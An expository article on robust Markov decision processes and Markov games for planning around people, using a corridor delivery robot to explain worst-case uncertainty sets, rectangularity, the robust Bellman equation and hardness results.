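# When worst-case environment models misrepresent strategic humans and other agents

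## What are the two ways to plan around other people and agents?

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision maker observes the current situation and picks an action, and chance determines what happens next. Operations researchers introduced the model around 1950, often to manage inventories. It is now a common starting point for robot planning and for reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act from rewards. An MDP has exactly one decision maker, and everything else, including any other people, is part of the environment.

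Planners seldom know exactly how an environment will behave. A planner using a robust MDP treats other people as part of that environment and prepares for the worst behaviour it considers possible. A game-theoretic planner instead models each person as a decision maker with their own aims and tries to predict what they will do. Because the two approaches represent other people differently, they can recommend opposite actions in the same situation.

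### A robot at the edge of a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has to cross a corridor that people use. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the problem with a set of states (the robot is at the edge with someone approaching, across the corridor, or stuck in the middle facing somebody) and a set of actions. At the edge, the robot can cross or take a detour that always works but delivers five steps later. The MDP also assigns rewards to the results, say 10 for getting across and −2 for a standoff. After a standoff, the run ends and somebody has to come and move the robot.

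The transition kernel, P, is the full table of probabilities P(s'|s,a) that state s' follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in each situation.

To compare policies, the planner needs a single score. The usual one, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also adopts, is the discounted return:

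R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the detour, which makes a delivery worth 10 arrive five steps late, is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. When the planner knows the kernel, standard algorithms can find an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. In the corridor, though, the odds of getting across depend on the person coming the other way.

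### Folding the pedestrian into the environment

Suppose the pedestrian either yields or walks on. If the pedestrian yields, the robot always gets across. If the pedestrian walks on, the robot gets across one time in ten and otherwise ends up in a standoff. The next state therefore depends on the current state, the robot's action a and the pedestrian's action b, but an MDP's transition function takes only the current state and a as inputs.

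The standard remedy is to average b away. If the pedestrian picks b in state s with probability μ(b|s), the planner sees the kernel

P_μ(s'|s,a) = Σ_b μ(b|s) · P(s'|s,a,b)

If 70 percent of people yield, the chance of getting across is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. Going is then worth 10 × 0.73 − 2 × 0.27 = 6.76, which is more than the detour is worth, so the robot should go. This calculation treats the pedestrian only as a probability, and it would be the same for an automatic door with a faulty sensor that opened 73 percent of the time.

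In the formula, μ depends on the state but not on the robot's action a, because the robot and the pedestrian move at the same time. In *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Alkoby and Stone criticize earlier models for letting the simulated human see the robot's action before responding, an assumption that suits a board game better than a hallway.

The averaging is exact when the other person follows a fixed rule. Game theorists noticed this early. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, a 1966 paper, covers the case in which one of two players is a "dummy", where the game reduces to a problem for a single decision maker.

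In practice, the planner doesn't know μ. A few days of watching the corridor might show only that between 40 and 90 percent of people yield. The chance of getting across then lies between 0.46 and 0.91. The planner's uncertainty about people is now uncertainty about an entry in the kernel, which an existing tool can handle.

### Planning for the worst kernel

The tool is the robust MDP. The planner writes down an uncertainty set 𝒫, the set of transition kernels it treats as possible, and solves

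max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

The robust planner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over the kernels in the set. This is often described as a contest with an imagined adversary called nature. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) has the decision maker choose a policy first. The adversary then observes it and chooses the probabilities that minimise the reward. In the corridor, nature sets the yielding rate at 40 percent. Going is then worth 3.52 and the detour is still worth 5.9, so the robust robot takes the detour.

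The detour guarantees 5.9 whatever the pedestrians do, but if 70 percent of people yield, the robot gives up an average of 0.86 per trip by taking it.

In most of this literature, the uncertainty set comes from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that engineers have to estimate transition probabilities, and that small errors in the estimates can make the resulting policy much worse. So they draw a statistical confidence region around the estimate and plan for the worst case inside it. This approach is attractive because it provides a guarantee. If the region contains the true transition probabilities with 95 percent probability, the robust policy earns at least its calculated worst-case return with at least 95 percent probability.

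That argument requires a true kernel that stays fixed while someone gathers data about it. This is a reasonable assumption for a slippery floor, but it is much less clear that office workers who are getting used to a robot have a fixed yielding rate.

Grand-Clément also shows that computing the worst-case return of even one given policy can be NP-hard for an arbitrary uncertainty set, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Tractable methods therefore mostly assume rectangularity, which means that nature chooses independently in each state or in each state-action pair.

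### Keeping the pedestrian as a player

The alternative is to keep b in the model and give the pedestrian a reward, which makes the model a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) define it, the game is in one of finitely many states at each stage. Each player picks an action, and the actions and the state together determine every player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. An MDP is a Markov game with one player.

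Lo and colleagues argue that robots among pedestrians need this formulation, and that treating people as part of the environment makes the planning problem ill-posed. An MDP assumes that transitions, rewards and values do not change over time, but the free floor space changes whenever someone takes a step. Robots that constantly replan move erratically, while those that plan far ahead as though the crowd stood still may find no way through and stop. This is called the freezing-robot problem.

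Part of that complaint is about a state description that leaves out too much, and adding everyone's position to the state partly fixes it. The same paper's formula for the planner's best action still averages over an estimate of what the pedestrians will do, so it is the folding formula with more information in s. A game goes further when the planner derives the pedestrian's policy from what the pedestrian wants instead of taking it as given.

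In the corridor, suppose the pedestrian loses 1 by pausing and an average of 5 by walking on when the robot goes. The pairs below give the robot's return first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian walks on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 10, −1 | −0.8, −5 |
| Robot detours | 5.9, −1 | 5.9, 0 |

(The −0.8 is the one-in-ten chance of a delivery set against the nine-in-ten chance of a standoff.)

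This is a general-sum game, where the two sides' interests may partly agree, and here both sides lose from a standoff. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is an example, and so is a corridor where the only pedestrian is a prankster who wants deliveries to fail.

A best response is the policy that best serves an agent's own goals, given what the others do. The pedestrian's best response is to yield if the robot goes, since −1 is better than −5, and to walk on if the robot takes the detour.

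A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. The robot's security value is 5.9, which it gets by taking the detour. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* describe the same idea for zero-sum games, as the reward a player can guarantee against a worst-case opponent. In those games, a player should also expect to get this reward against a competent opponent, but in a general-sum game the security value can be much lower than the reward the player could achieve.

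A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. The corridor has three. In the first, the robot goes and the pedestrian yields. In the second, the robot detours and the pedestrian walks on. In the third, each chooses at random, with the robot going 20 percent of the time and the pedestrian yielding about 62 percent of the time. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the two will follow. This is a weakness of the game-theoretic approach, because a robot and a pedestrian following different equilibria can still meet head-on.

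A Stackelberg equilibrium removes that ambiguity by having a leader commit to a policy first and a follower best-respond to it. If the robot visibly commits to going, the pedestrian yields and the robot scores 10, compared with 5.9 for the robust plan. But this prediction holds only if the pedestrian notices the commitment, believes it and dislikes a standoff as much as the payoffs in the table imply. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone, the same policy scores −0.8.

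### Where the two approaches came from

The game approach came first, with Lloyd Shapley's "Stochastic games" in 1953. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley's paper with the first general dynamic model of a game. His version had two players with opposed interests and was certain to end eventually. He proved that it has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. A. M. Fink later extended the result to many players and general-sum rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

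Robust MDPs go back to J. K. Satia and Roy Lave's 1973 paper, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They tried a Bayesian approach and one they called game-theoretic, which had a pessimistic max-min version and an optimistic max-max version. Iyengar points out that they never showed that their procedure for evaluating a policy converges. In 1994, *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* gave new algorithms for sets of transition probabilities described by linear inequalities, and suggested that these inequalities could encode confidence limits or even verbal statements about how likely something is.

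The field grew quickly after two lines of work reduced the computation needed. Iyengar's report, published in a journal in 2005, identified rectangularity as the condition under which the usual step-by-step methods still work, and showed that for suitable uncertainty sets the robust problem takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently reached similar algorithms and published their full account, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the same year. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) built the uncertainty set from an observed history of the process, so that the policy comes with a probabilistic guarantee.

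In these later papers, the adversary represents sampling error. The problem is called a game because it has a max and a min, and the second player doesn't stand for any particular person. More recently, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the adversary to represent any shift between the setting where a policy was trained and the one where it is used. They also warn that too strong an adversary makes a policy prepare for unrealistic cases and behave too cautiously. Using the same method for a corridor full of people extends the adversary's role further, and the folding formula makes this extension seem to need no extra justification.

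### What does the folding step throw away?

When a planner treats people as part of the environment, it first loses information about their goals. The 70 percent measures how often people yield, not why. They may yield in one building because they are afraid of the robot, and in another because the lift is slow and they are in no hurry. A bolder robot would get more room only in the first building, even though μ is the same in both. Without goals, the planner also has no basis for ruling out any behavior. Its uncertainty set may include pedestrians who repeatedly walk into standoffs, losing 5 each time when they would have lost only 1 by pausing.

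μ(b|s) also leaves out memory, because it depends only on the current state. Someone the robot cut off this morning may refuse to give way this afternoon. A planner can add the morning's events to the state, but every remembered fact multiplies the number of states, and the robot may never have observed the facts that matter. Wang and colleagues note that when hidden variables drive a system, its behaviour appears to depend on its history, and in such cases they give the adversary memory.

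Modeling people one at a time also misses coordination between them. Suppose two people approach a robot and each yields 70 percent of the time. If they decide separately, both yield 49 percent of the time. If they are colleagues deep in conversation who move together, both yield 70 percent of the time. A planner that adds each person to its model separately calculates 49 percent in both cases. Treating the pair as a single actor fixes this for one encounter, but not for staff who have agreed among themselves how to deal with the robot throughout the building.

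People's reaction to the robot is the hardest loss to repair. That 70 percent was measured while the robot was following an earlier policy. Lo and colleagues cite evidence that people move differently around a robot than around one another, and that this has caused planners trained on purely human crowds to fail. Once the staff have learned that the robot always takes the detour, they have no reason to yield, and a new survey of the corridor would make the detour look wise. Nature in a robust MDP also responds to the policy, but only to make outcomes worse, and only within the limits of the uncertainty set.

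## What does rectangularity allow the environment to do?

Rectangularity makes robust planning tractable, but it also makes the planner prepare for environments whose behaviour in one state is unrelated to their behaviour in another.

### Separate choices in each state

Let 𝒫_s be the set of possible transitions out of state s, covering all the actions available there. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of these smaller sets, with one factor for each state:

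𝒫 = 𝒫_s₁ × 𝒫_s₂ × 𝒫_s₃ × …

A Cartesian product contains every combination that takes one member from each factor. A rectangle is an example, since any horizontal position inside it can be paired with any vertical position. A disc isn't a product, because a point at its far right edge can't also be near the top.

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it has a separate factor 𝒫_sa for each state-action pair. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the reverse isn't true. The difference matters when two actions depend on the same unknown. Suppose a robot meets someone head-on and can pass on the left or right. A clear pass is worth 10 and a blocked one 0. The person blocks exactly one side, so if the left is clear with probability p, the right is clear with probability 1 − p.

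An s-rectangular set can keep that link between the two actions, so the robot can toss a coin and expect 5, whatever p is. In an sa-rectangular set, nature picks the two probabilities separately and can make both zero, as if the person stood on both sides at once, so the robot's guarantee drops to 0. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, says that sa-rectangular sets in effect let nature observe the action before it picks the transitions. Here, the person would wait to see which side the robot takes and then step in front of it.

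Grand-Clément gives a practical test for s-rectangularity, using a diagram of the model with the uncertain transitions labeled. No parameter may appear in the transitions out of two different states, and no constraint may connect those transitions. Equivalently, for any two kernels in the set, combining the transitions for some states from one with the transitions for the remaining states from the other must produce a kernel that is also in the set. So if an s-rectangular set includes a building where everyone is in a hurry and a building where nobody is, it must also include one where people rush through the lobby and walk slowly on the stairs.

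The delivery robot's corridor passes this test easily, because only one state has uncertain transitions. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two such states, s₀ and s₁. With γ = 0.9, it works like this:

- In s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁ with probability p, and otherwise to an ending worth 5.
- In s₁, action a₁ leads to an ending worth −10 with probability p′, and otherwise to one worth 10.
- Action a₂ swaps the two probabilities in each state.

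The set is s-rectangular if p and p′ can vary independently between 0 and 1, but not if p must equal p′, because fixing the transitions out of s₀ then also fixes those out of s₁.

Suppose a policy takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁. When the parameters are free, nature sets p = 1, which always leads to s₁, and p′ = 0, which then always leads to the worst ending. The worst-case return is −10 × 0.9², or −8.1. When p = p′, nature can't do both. Its worst choice is p at about 0.39, and the policy still returns about 2.05. Each transition on its own has the same range of probabilities in both models, yet the policy looks disastrous when the parameters are free and acceptable when they must be equal.

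The link affects a policy's worst case only when it prevents the worst values in different states from occurring together. Taking a₁ in both states has a worst case of −8.1 with or without the link, because the worst values are p = 1 and p′ = 1, and nature can choose both even when they must be equal. Tossing a coin in both states guarantees 2.25 either way.

### The robust Bellman equation

Planners usually solve an ordinary MDP by working backwards from the values of later states. The value v(s) of a state is the best discounted return the planner can expect from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

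v(s) = max over a of Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s') + γ·v(s') ]

The right-hand side uses only the transitions out of s. This allows dynamic programming, which splits one long problem into a small problem for each state.

For the robust version, start with a fixed policy π and look for nature's worst kernel. In each state, nature picks the transitions that minimise the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

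v_π(s) = min over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σ_a π(a|s) · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s') + γ·v_π(s') ]

A separate minimisation in each state gives the transition probabilities out of that state. For v_π to be the true worst-case return, a single kernel in the uncertainty set must combine all of these solutions. A Cartesian product always includes such a kernel because it contains every combination. In the example with p = p′, the minimisation in s₀ gives p = 1 and the one in s₁ gives p′ = 0, and no kernel in the set has both.

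Nature can also minimise the planner's value in every state at once, which gives the worst return from every starting point. Later values enter the sum with non-negative weights, so lowering the value of one state can't raise the value of another. In effect, nature solves an MDP of its own, where its "action" in state s is a choice from 𝒫_s.

The planner also chooses separately in each state, so the last step is to add its maximisation. This gives the robust Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets:

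v(s) = max over π(·|s) of min over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σ_a π(a|s) · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s') + γ·v(s') ]

With an sa-rectangular set, nature can minimise for each action on its own, so the planner only has to compare one number per action:

v(s) = max over a of min over P_sa in 𝒫_sa of Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s') + γ·v(s') ]

This also means that the planner never needs to randomise when the set is sa-rectangular. When the set is only s-rectangular, the best policy may have to randomise, as the robot did when passing the pedestrian, and the probabilities may be irrational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with just two states and two actions, the best policy takes an action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

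The planner can solve the equation by value iteration, starting with any guess for v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side in every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 44 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 1 percent of its original size when γ = 0.9.

### One backup with numbers

A backup is one application of the right-hand side at one state. Suppose a safe action leads to a state with a discounted value of 6. A risky action leads to a state with a discounted value of 10 with an estimated probability of 0.8, and otherwise to a state with a value of 0. Neither action gives an immediate reward.

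An ordinary planner calculates 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 for the risky action and takes it. If the 0.8 estimate could be wrong by up to 0.25 in either direction, nature picks the lowest probability it can, 0.55, and the value of the risky action falls to 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. The robust planner therefore takes the safe action and records 6 as the value of the state. It would still have taken the risky action with any margin below 0.2.

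The recorded value then feeds into the backups of earlier states, where nature picks again. Suppose a plan works only if three risky steps all succeed, each with an estimated probability of 0.8. An ordinary planner gives the plan a 51 percent chance. A rectangular nature can use the full margin at every step, lowering each probability to 0.55 and the plan's chance to about 17 percent. This caution is sensible only if all three estimates could plausibly be that wrong at the same time.

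### What the planner loses without rectangularity

Without rectangularity, evaluating even one policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting a proof from Joel Goh and coauthors. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Nobody has found an efficient general method for solving that problem.

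The proof turns each of the network's n points into a state with only one action, so the planner has nothing to decide. The planner earns 1 whenever the process is at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. Nature distributes the transition probabilities over the network's links to try to keep the process away from the start. But the probabilities of all the transitions into a state must also add up to 1. This breaks rectangularity, because a higher probability of moving from one state to a destination leaves less probability for transitions there from the other states.

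Under the rule, the process spends equal time in the long run in each state it keeps returning to, so it gets back to the start within n steps on average. The planner's return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), which is what it earns from visiting the start exactly once every n steps. Nature can hold the return to this bound only if the network has a complete tour. So a fast way to compute the worst-case return would also be a fast way to tell whether a tour exists. For n = 10 and γ = 0.9, the test is whether the worst-case return is about 1.54. Without the rule, the set would be rectangular and the problem would be easy, because nature could steer the process into a loop that avoids the start, if the network has one.

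Approximation doesn't fully avoid this difficulty. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can evaluate policies over general non-rectangular sets in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the number of digits of accuracy. The best realistic hope is a method whose running time multiplies with each extra digit.

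Rectangularity doesn't fully determine whether a problem is easy or hard, though. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lₚ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) showed that the general hardness proof for non-rectangular sets doesn't carry over to sets that only cap the kernel's total distance from an estimate. Some problems with sa-rectangular sets are hard, too. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) proved that a standard algorithm is efficient for two common ways of measuring distance, and gave hardness results for others.

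A planner that knows the transitions and is unsure only about the rewards doesn't need rectangularity, because the return is a linear function of the rewards. But *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard when the planner is unsure about both and the rewards are linked across states, even if the set of transitions is sa-rectangular.

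Another loss is that the best policy may need memory. Grand-Clément describes a planner that repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and nature fixes which is which at the start. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, which returns about 2.37 with γ = 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once and then sticks with whichever action leads to the good state returns about 4.29.

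This example is s-rectangular, since only one state has uncertain transitions. Memory helps because nature has just two options and no intermediate ones. If nature could also make both actions work half the time, the planner would learn nothing useful from the first result and might as well keep tossing the coin. A policy that depends only on the current state is always good enough if the set is closed, s-rectangular and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its kernels. For general sets, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that the best policy may depend on the whole history.

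Memory helps here because nature's choice stays fixed long enough for the planner to learn it. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) builds on this idea for planners evaluated by long-run average reward. It shows how to convert a learning algorithm into an optimal robust policy for non-rectangular sets, provided that the algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy grows more slowly than time.

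Without rectangularity, there may also be no single policy that is best from every start. Grand-Clément shows this with a version of the p = p′ example where only the first reward counts. In s₁, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble earns 2p − 1 on average. A planner that is certain to start in s₁ should play safe, because the worst case for the gamble is p = 0, which loses 1.

Now suppose the planner starts in s₀ or s₁ with equal probability. The best action in s₀ earns 1 − p, so the worst case there is p = 1. Nature must use the same p in both states, and the planner can exploit this by gambling half the time in s₁. Its expected payoff is then 0.25 whatever p is, whereas always playing safe in s₁ guarantees only 0. The right action in s₁ therefore depends on where the planner might have started, even though it observes its current state. If the planner knows its starting state in advance,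 a policy that remembers that state can be optimal for every starting state.

Li and colleagues describe this kind of problem as time-inconsistent. A plan that was optimal at the start may no longer look optimal partway through, so the planner can't build it by working backwards from the end.

### Could a weaker assumption do the same job?

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets are the only ones that let dynamic programming find the correct worst-case return for every possible reward function.

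The proof uses a condition called simultaneous solvability, which holds if, for any costs attached to the transitions, some single kernel in the set minimises the expected cost in every state at once. If a convex set allows certain transitions in the lobby and certain transitions on the stairs, but not the two together, then some choice of costs gives the missing combination a lower expected cost than every kernel in the set. With those costs, nature can't minimise in both places, and the Bellman equation gives a worst case that no kernel in the set can produce.

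Without the assumption of convexity, dynamic programming can work even when the set of kernels is not rectangular. Grand-Clément gives an example with four kernels at the corners of a square, which form a rectangular set, and a fifth at the centre. Adding the fifth makes the set non-rectangular, but dynamic programming still works because the centre is never the only worst case. The exact requirement is that the set becomes rectangular once it includes all mixtures of its kernels.

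Similarly, if a convex, closed set has a policy that is best from every starting point, whatever the rewards and discount factor, then the set must be s-rectangular. If there is always such a policy that never randomises, the set must be sa-rectangular.

These theorems require the method to work for every reward function. If rewards don't depend on the next state, dynamic programming also works for some non-rectangular sets. In r-rectangular sets, for example, all transitions are mixtures of a few shared factors, and nature picks each factor independently. But Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that in such cases some rectangular set always gives every policy the same worst-case return. The non-rectangular set may describe the planner's uncertainty better, but it leads to the same decisions. A planner has to give up dynamic programming in its usual form to get different answers from linked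 uncertainty.

### Which disturbances fit?

Rectangularity suits disturbances that can be bad in one state regardless of what happens in others, as estimation errors can be. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) mention healthcare models, where the states are a patient's possible conditions and researchers estimate how likely each condition is to improve or worsen. If the data for each condition come from different patients, knowing the error for mild cases doesn't help predict the error for severe ones.

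Wear fits rectangularity if it is local. A loose tile in one corridor does not affect the floor of another, but a worn wheel slips everywhere, so a single unknown affects every state. Weather can also be local, as when a drone meets a gust at one street corner and still air at the next, or widespread, as when a storm covers the whole route. People's habits often carry over from one state to another, since someone who is impatient at one door is likely to be impatient at the next.

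Gusts also change between visits, while nature in a robust MDP usually picks one kernel and keeps it. *Beyond discounted returns* proves that letting nature pick again at every step, using everything that has happened so far, doesn't change the planner's best guarantee when returns are discounted and the set is closed, convex and s-rectangular.

Even when estimation errors are independent, a rectangular set is larger than it needs to be. Suppose a planner estimates ten transition probabilities from separate data. Each estimate has about a 16 percent chance of being too optimistic by at least one standard error (the typical size of an estimation error). The chance that all ten are that optimistic at once is about one in a hundred million. A rectangular set that allows each error on its own must also allow all ten together, and that combination is often the worst case in the set.

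A more efficient set limits the total error instead, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors in others. Li and colleagues note that, as data grows, the smallest possible confidence sets are ellipsoids (stretched balls), which aren't rectangular. Kumar and colleagues add that the smallest rectangular set around a ball can be larger than the ball by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. A disc fills 79 percent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25 percent of its cube. Most of the extra space is near the corners, where many estimates are badly wrong at once.

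If a planner runs value iteration on an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, it solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the ellipsoid. The guarantee is still valid because this larger set contains every kernel in the ellipsoid. But it can be much lower than necessary, and Li and colleagues warn that the policy may be too cautious to perform well on new data.

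## Is the worst-case environment already a player in a game?

For the usual rectangular uncertainty sets and discounted rewards, the worst-case environment is already a player in a game. Solving the robust MDP gives the same guarantee as solving a two-player zero-sum game in which the opponent chooses transition kernels from the set. The type of rectangularity determines whether the opponent moves after the planner or at the same time.

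### Building the game

Grand-Clément turns an sa-rectangular robust MDP into a game by splitting each time step into two turns, one for the planner and one for nature. In state s, the planner picks an action a, which moves the game to an intermediate position (s, a) and earns no reward. Nature then picks next-state probabilities from 𝒫_sa. The planner receives the expected reward for that step, nature loses the same amount, and the next state is drawn from those probabilities. To account for the extra turn, each turn discounts by √γ, which is about 0.95 when γ = 0.9, and the rewards must be rescaled to match.

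With a convex s-rectangular set, the worst-case environment is already a player in a game. In each state s, the planner picks an action while nature picks a table of next-state probabilities, with one row for every action the planner might take. Only the row for the action taken counts. The two move simultaneously, as in the game Shapley introduced in 1953. Rectangularity then means that nature's move in one state doesn't limit its moves in another, which game theorists take for granted for any player.

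An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many kernels, but nature may need only a few of them. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that a worst kernel for a stationary policy can always be found at a corner of the set. If the set has finitely many corners, nature needs only finitely many moves. In the delivery robot's corridor, where between 40 and 90 percent of people yield, nature needs two moves, setting the share at 40 percent or at 90 percent.

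The translation also works in reverse. Suppose an opponent picks an action b and affects the planner's rewards only through the next state. If the planner lets the probabilities μ(b|s) in the folding formula range over everything the opponent could do, the resulting kernels form a convex s-rectangular set, because the opponent can mix its actions independently in each state. If the opponent sees the planner's action first, μ can also depend on a, and the set becomes sa-rectangular. Folding a hostile opponent into the environment therefore leaves the planner's best guarantee unchanged, as long as the planner doesn't replace μ with a single estimate.

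Algorithms also carry over between Markov games and robust MDPs. In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski published a fast method for Markov games and claimed to prove that it converges. In *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) found small games in which it loops forever without reaching a solution. Their replacement converges, works for both kinds of problem, and was several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent methods in their tests. The main computational difference is the small problem solved in each state, which is a matrix game in a Markov game and an optimisation over 𝒫_s in a robust MDP.

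### What is a guess worth?

The robot that had to pass someone on the left or right was in effect playing a guessing game. In a simpler version, the planner and nature each call heads or tails, and the planner earns 1 if the calls match and 0 otherwise. If the planner calls heads with probability x and nature calls heads with probability p, independently, the planner expects

x·p + (1 − x)·(1 − p)

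In the sa-rectangular case, nature observes the planner's action and then chooses the opposite one, so the planner gets 0 even if it picks its action by coin toss.

In the s-rectangular case, nature knows x but not the planner's call. If the planner calls heads 70 percent of the time, nature always chooses tails and the planner gets 0.3 on average. With x = 1/2, the planner averages 1/2 whatever p is, and no other x guarantees that much. Nature knows the planner's policy in both cases, so the planner gains only from hiding the outcome of its coin toss.

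The second case is an equilibrium only if nature can randomise too. If nature must choose either heads or tails, the planner does better by matching that choice every time than by randomising. Wang and colleagues identify this as a difference between robust MDPs and games, since a solution to the robust Bellman equation need not be an equilibrium. The problem disappears if nature's set of options is convex, because the set then includes every mixture of heads and tails. Nature can choose p = 1/2, and neither side gains by changing its odds.

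### Who gets to see the action first?

A goalkeeper facing a penalty has to start diving at about the moment of the kick, so the kicker benefits from being unpredictable. Companies submitting sealed bids are in a similar position. But a shop that posts its prices gives its rival time to read and undercut them. Randomising the prices doesn't protect the shop, because the rival responds to the price on display.

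Wang and colleagues give an inventory example. A shopkeeper decides how much stock to order, and customers decide how much to buy without knowing the size of the order. An s-rectangular set is consistent with this. An sa-rectangular set allows demand to be low whenever the order is large and high whenever it is small, as if the customers knew the size of the order and wanted the shop to fail.

They also give an example where an sa-rectangular set is reasonable even though no opponent observes the agent's action. A self-driving car can turn left, turn right or go straight, and each choice leads to a different road. Uncertainty about one road has little to do with uncertainty about the others. The set describes these separate gaps in knowledge, but the mathematics is the same as for an opponent who sees which way the car turns before acting.

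A planner that wrongly assumes its opponent sees the action is too pessimistic, and in the guessing task it would value every policy at 0. If it wrongly assumes the opponent can't see the action, it relies on a guarantee that doesn't hold, so it expects 1/2 but may get 0.

The right assumption for a robot among people may depend on how long each time step lasts. A pedestrian can't react within a tenth of a second, so the reaction belongs in the next step. If a step lasts two seconds, the pedestrian can see the robot set off and respond before the step ends.

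### Why doesn't memory help the adversary?

Robust planning usually assumes that nature keeps one transition kernel. But if returns are discounted and the uncertainty set is closed and rectangular, a stationary policy's guarantee also holds against an opponent who remembers everything and adapts its behaviour at every step, provided that each of its moves lies inside the set.

When the planner's policy is stationary, nature solves an MDP of its own. Like any MDP, it has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, which for nature means a fixed kernel. Nature therefore can't do more harm by remembering the planner's past moves than it can with the worst fixed kernel.

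Using memory does not improve the planner's guarantee when the set is convex and s-rectangular. Let v be the most that a stationary policy can guarantee. The minimax theorem implies that nature has a fixed kernel against which no policy earns more than v, even one that uses the whole history. So v is the planner's best guarantee against a fixed nature, and the optimal stationary policy also guarantees v against an adaptive one. For sa-rectangular sets, the same conclusion holds without convexity.

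In the corridor, this covers a prankster who studies the robot for weeks and picks the worst moments to get in its way. If the prankster's chance of yielding is at least 40 percent in every encounter, whatever has happened before, the robot still earns at least 3.52 per trip on average by going.

Convexity matters if the planner relies on memory. In the earlier example with a good state and a bad state, sticking with the better action after one random pick earned 4.29, but only because nature had to keep its choice. If nature can choose again on each visit, it can defeat this strategy by switching after the first round. The planner that sticks with one action then earns 0.45, while the one that keeps tossing a coin still earns 2.37.

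Rectangularity also matters. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a dispatcher who sends a robot to room A or room B every minute. The robot starts in A and earns 1 whenever it doesn't have to move. The dispatcher may choose A with any probability, but that probability can't depend on which room the robot is in, so the uncertainty set isn't rectangular. With γ = 0.9, a dispatcher who never changes the probability can't get the robot's return below about 4.99, because about half the instructions send it to the room it is already in. A dispatcher who can change the probability every minute alternates between B and A and keeps the return at 0.

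With a rectangular set, nature could do the same damage without memory by using a fixed kernel that sends the robot from A to B and from B to A. Such a kernel can specify a separate transition for each state, which is all an adaptive dispatcher needs here.

Grand-Clément also proves that links between states are irrelevant if the opponent chooses again at every step after seeing the state. The planner's best guarantee is then the best that a stationary policy can guarantee over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original set. If the opponent also sees the action, the same holds with the smallest sa-rectangular set. In the example where p had to equal p′, one policy's worst-case return falls from 2.05 to −8.1 if the opponent can reset the shared number between the two states, the same as with no link. A rectangular set can therefore be the right model even when one mood governs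 a person's behaviour everywhere, if that mood can change between encounters.

These results can fail when the planner maximizes its long-run average reward instead of a discounted return. Grand-Clément and colleagues use a game called the Big Match to show this. Each day nature picks 0 or 1 and the planner tries to guess the number, earning a reward of 1 if the guess is right. The first time the planner guesses 1, the game freezes and that day's reward repeats forever.

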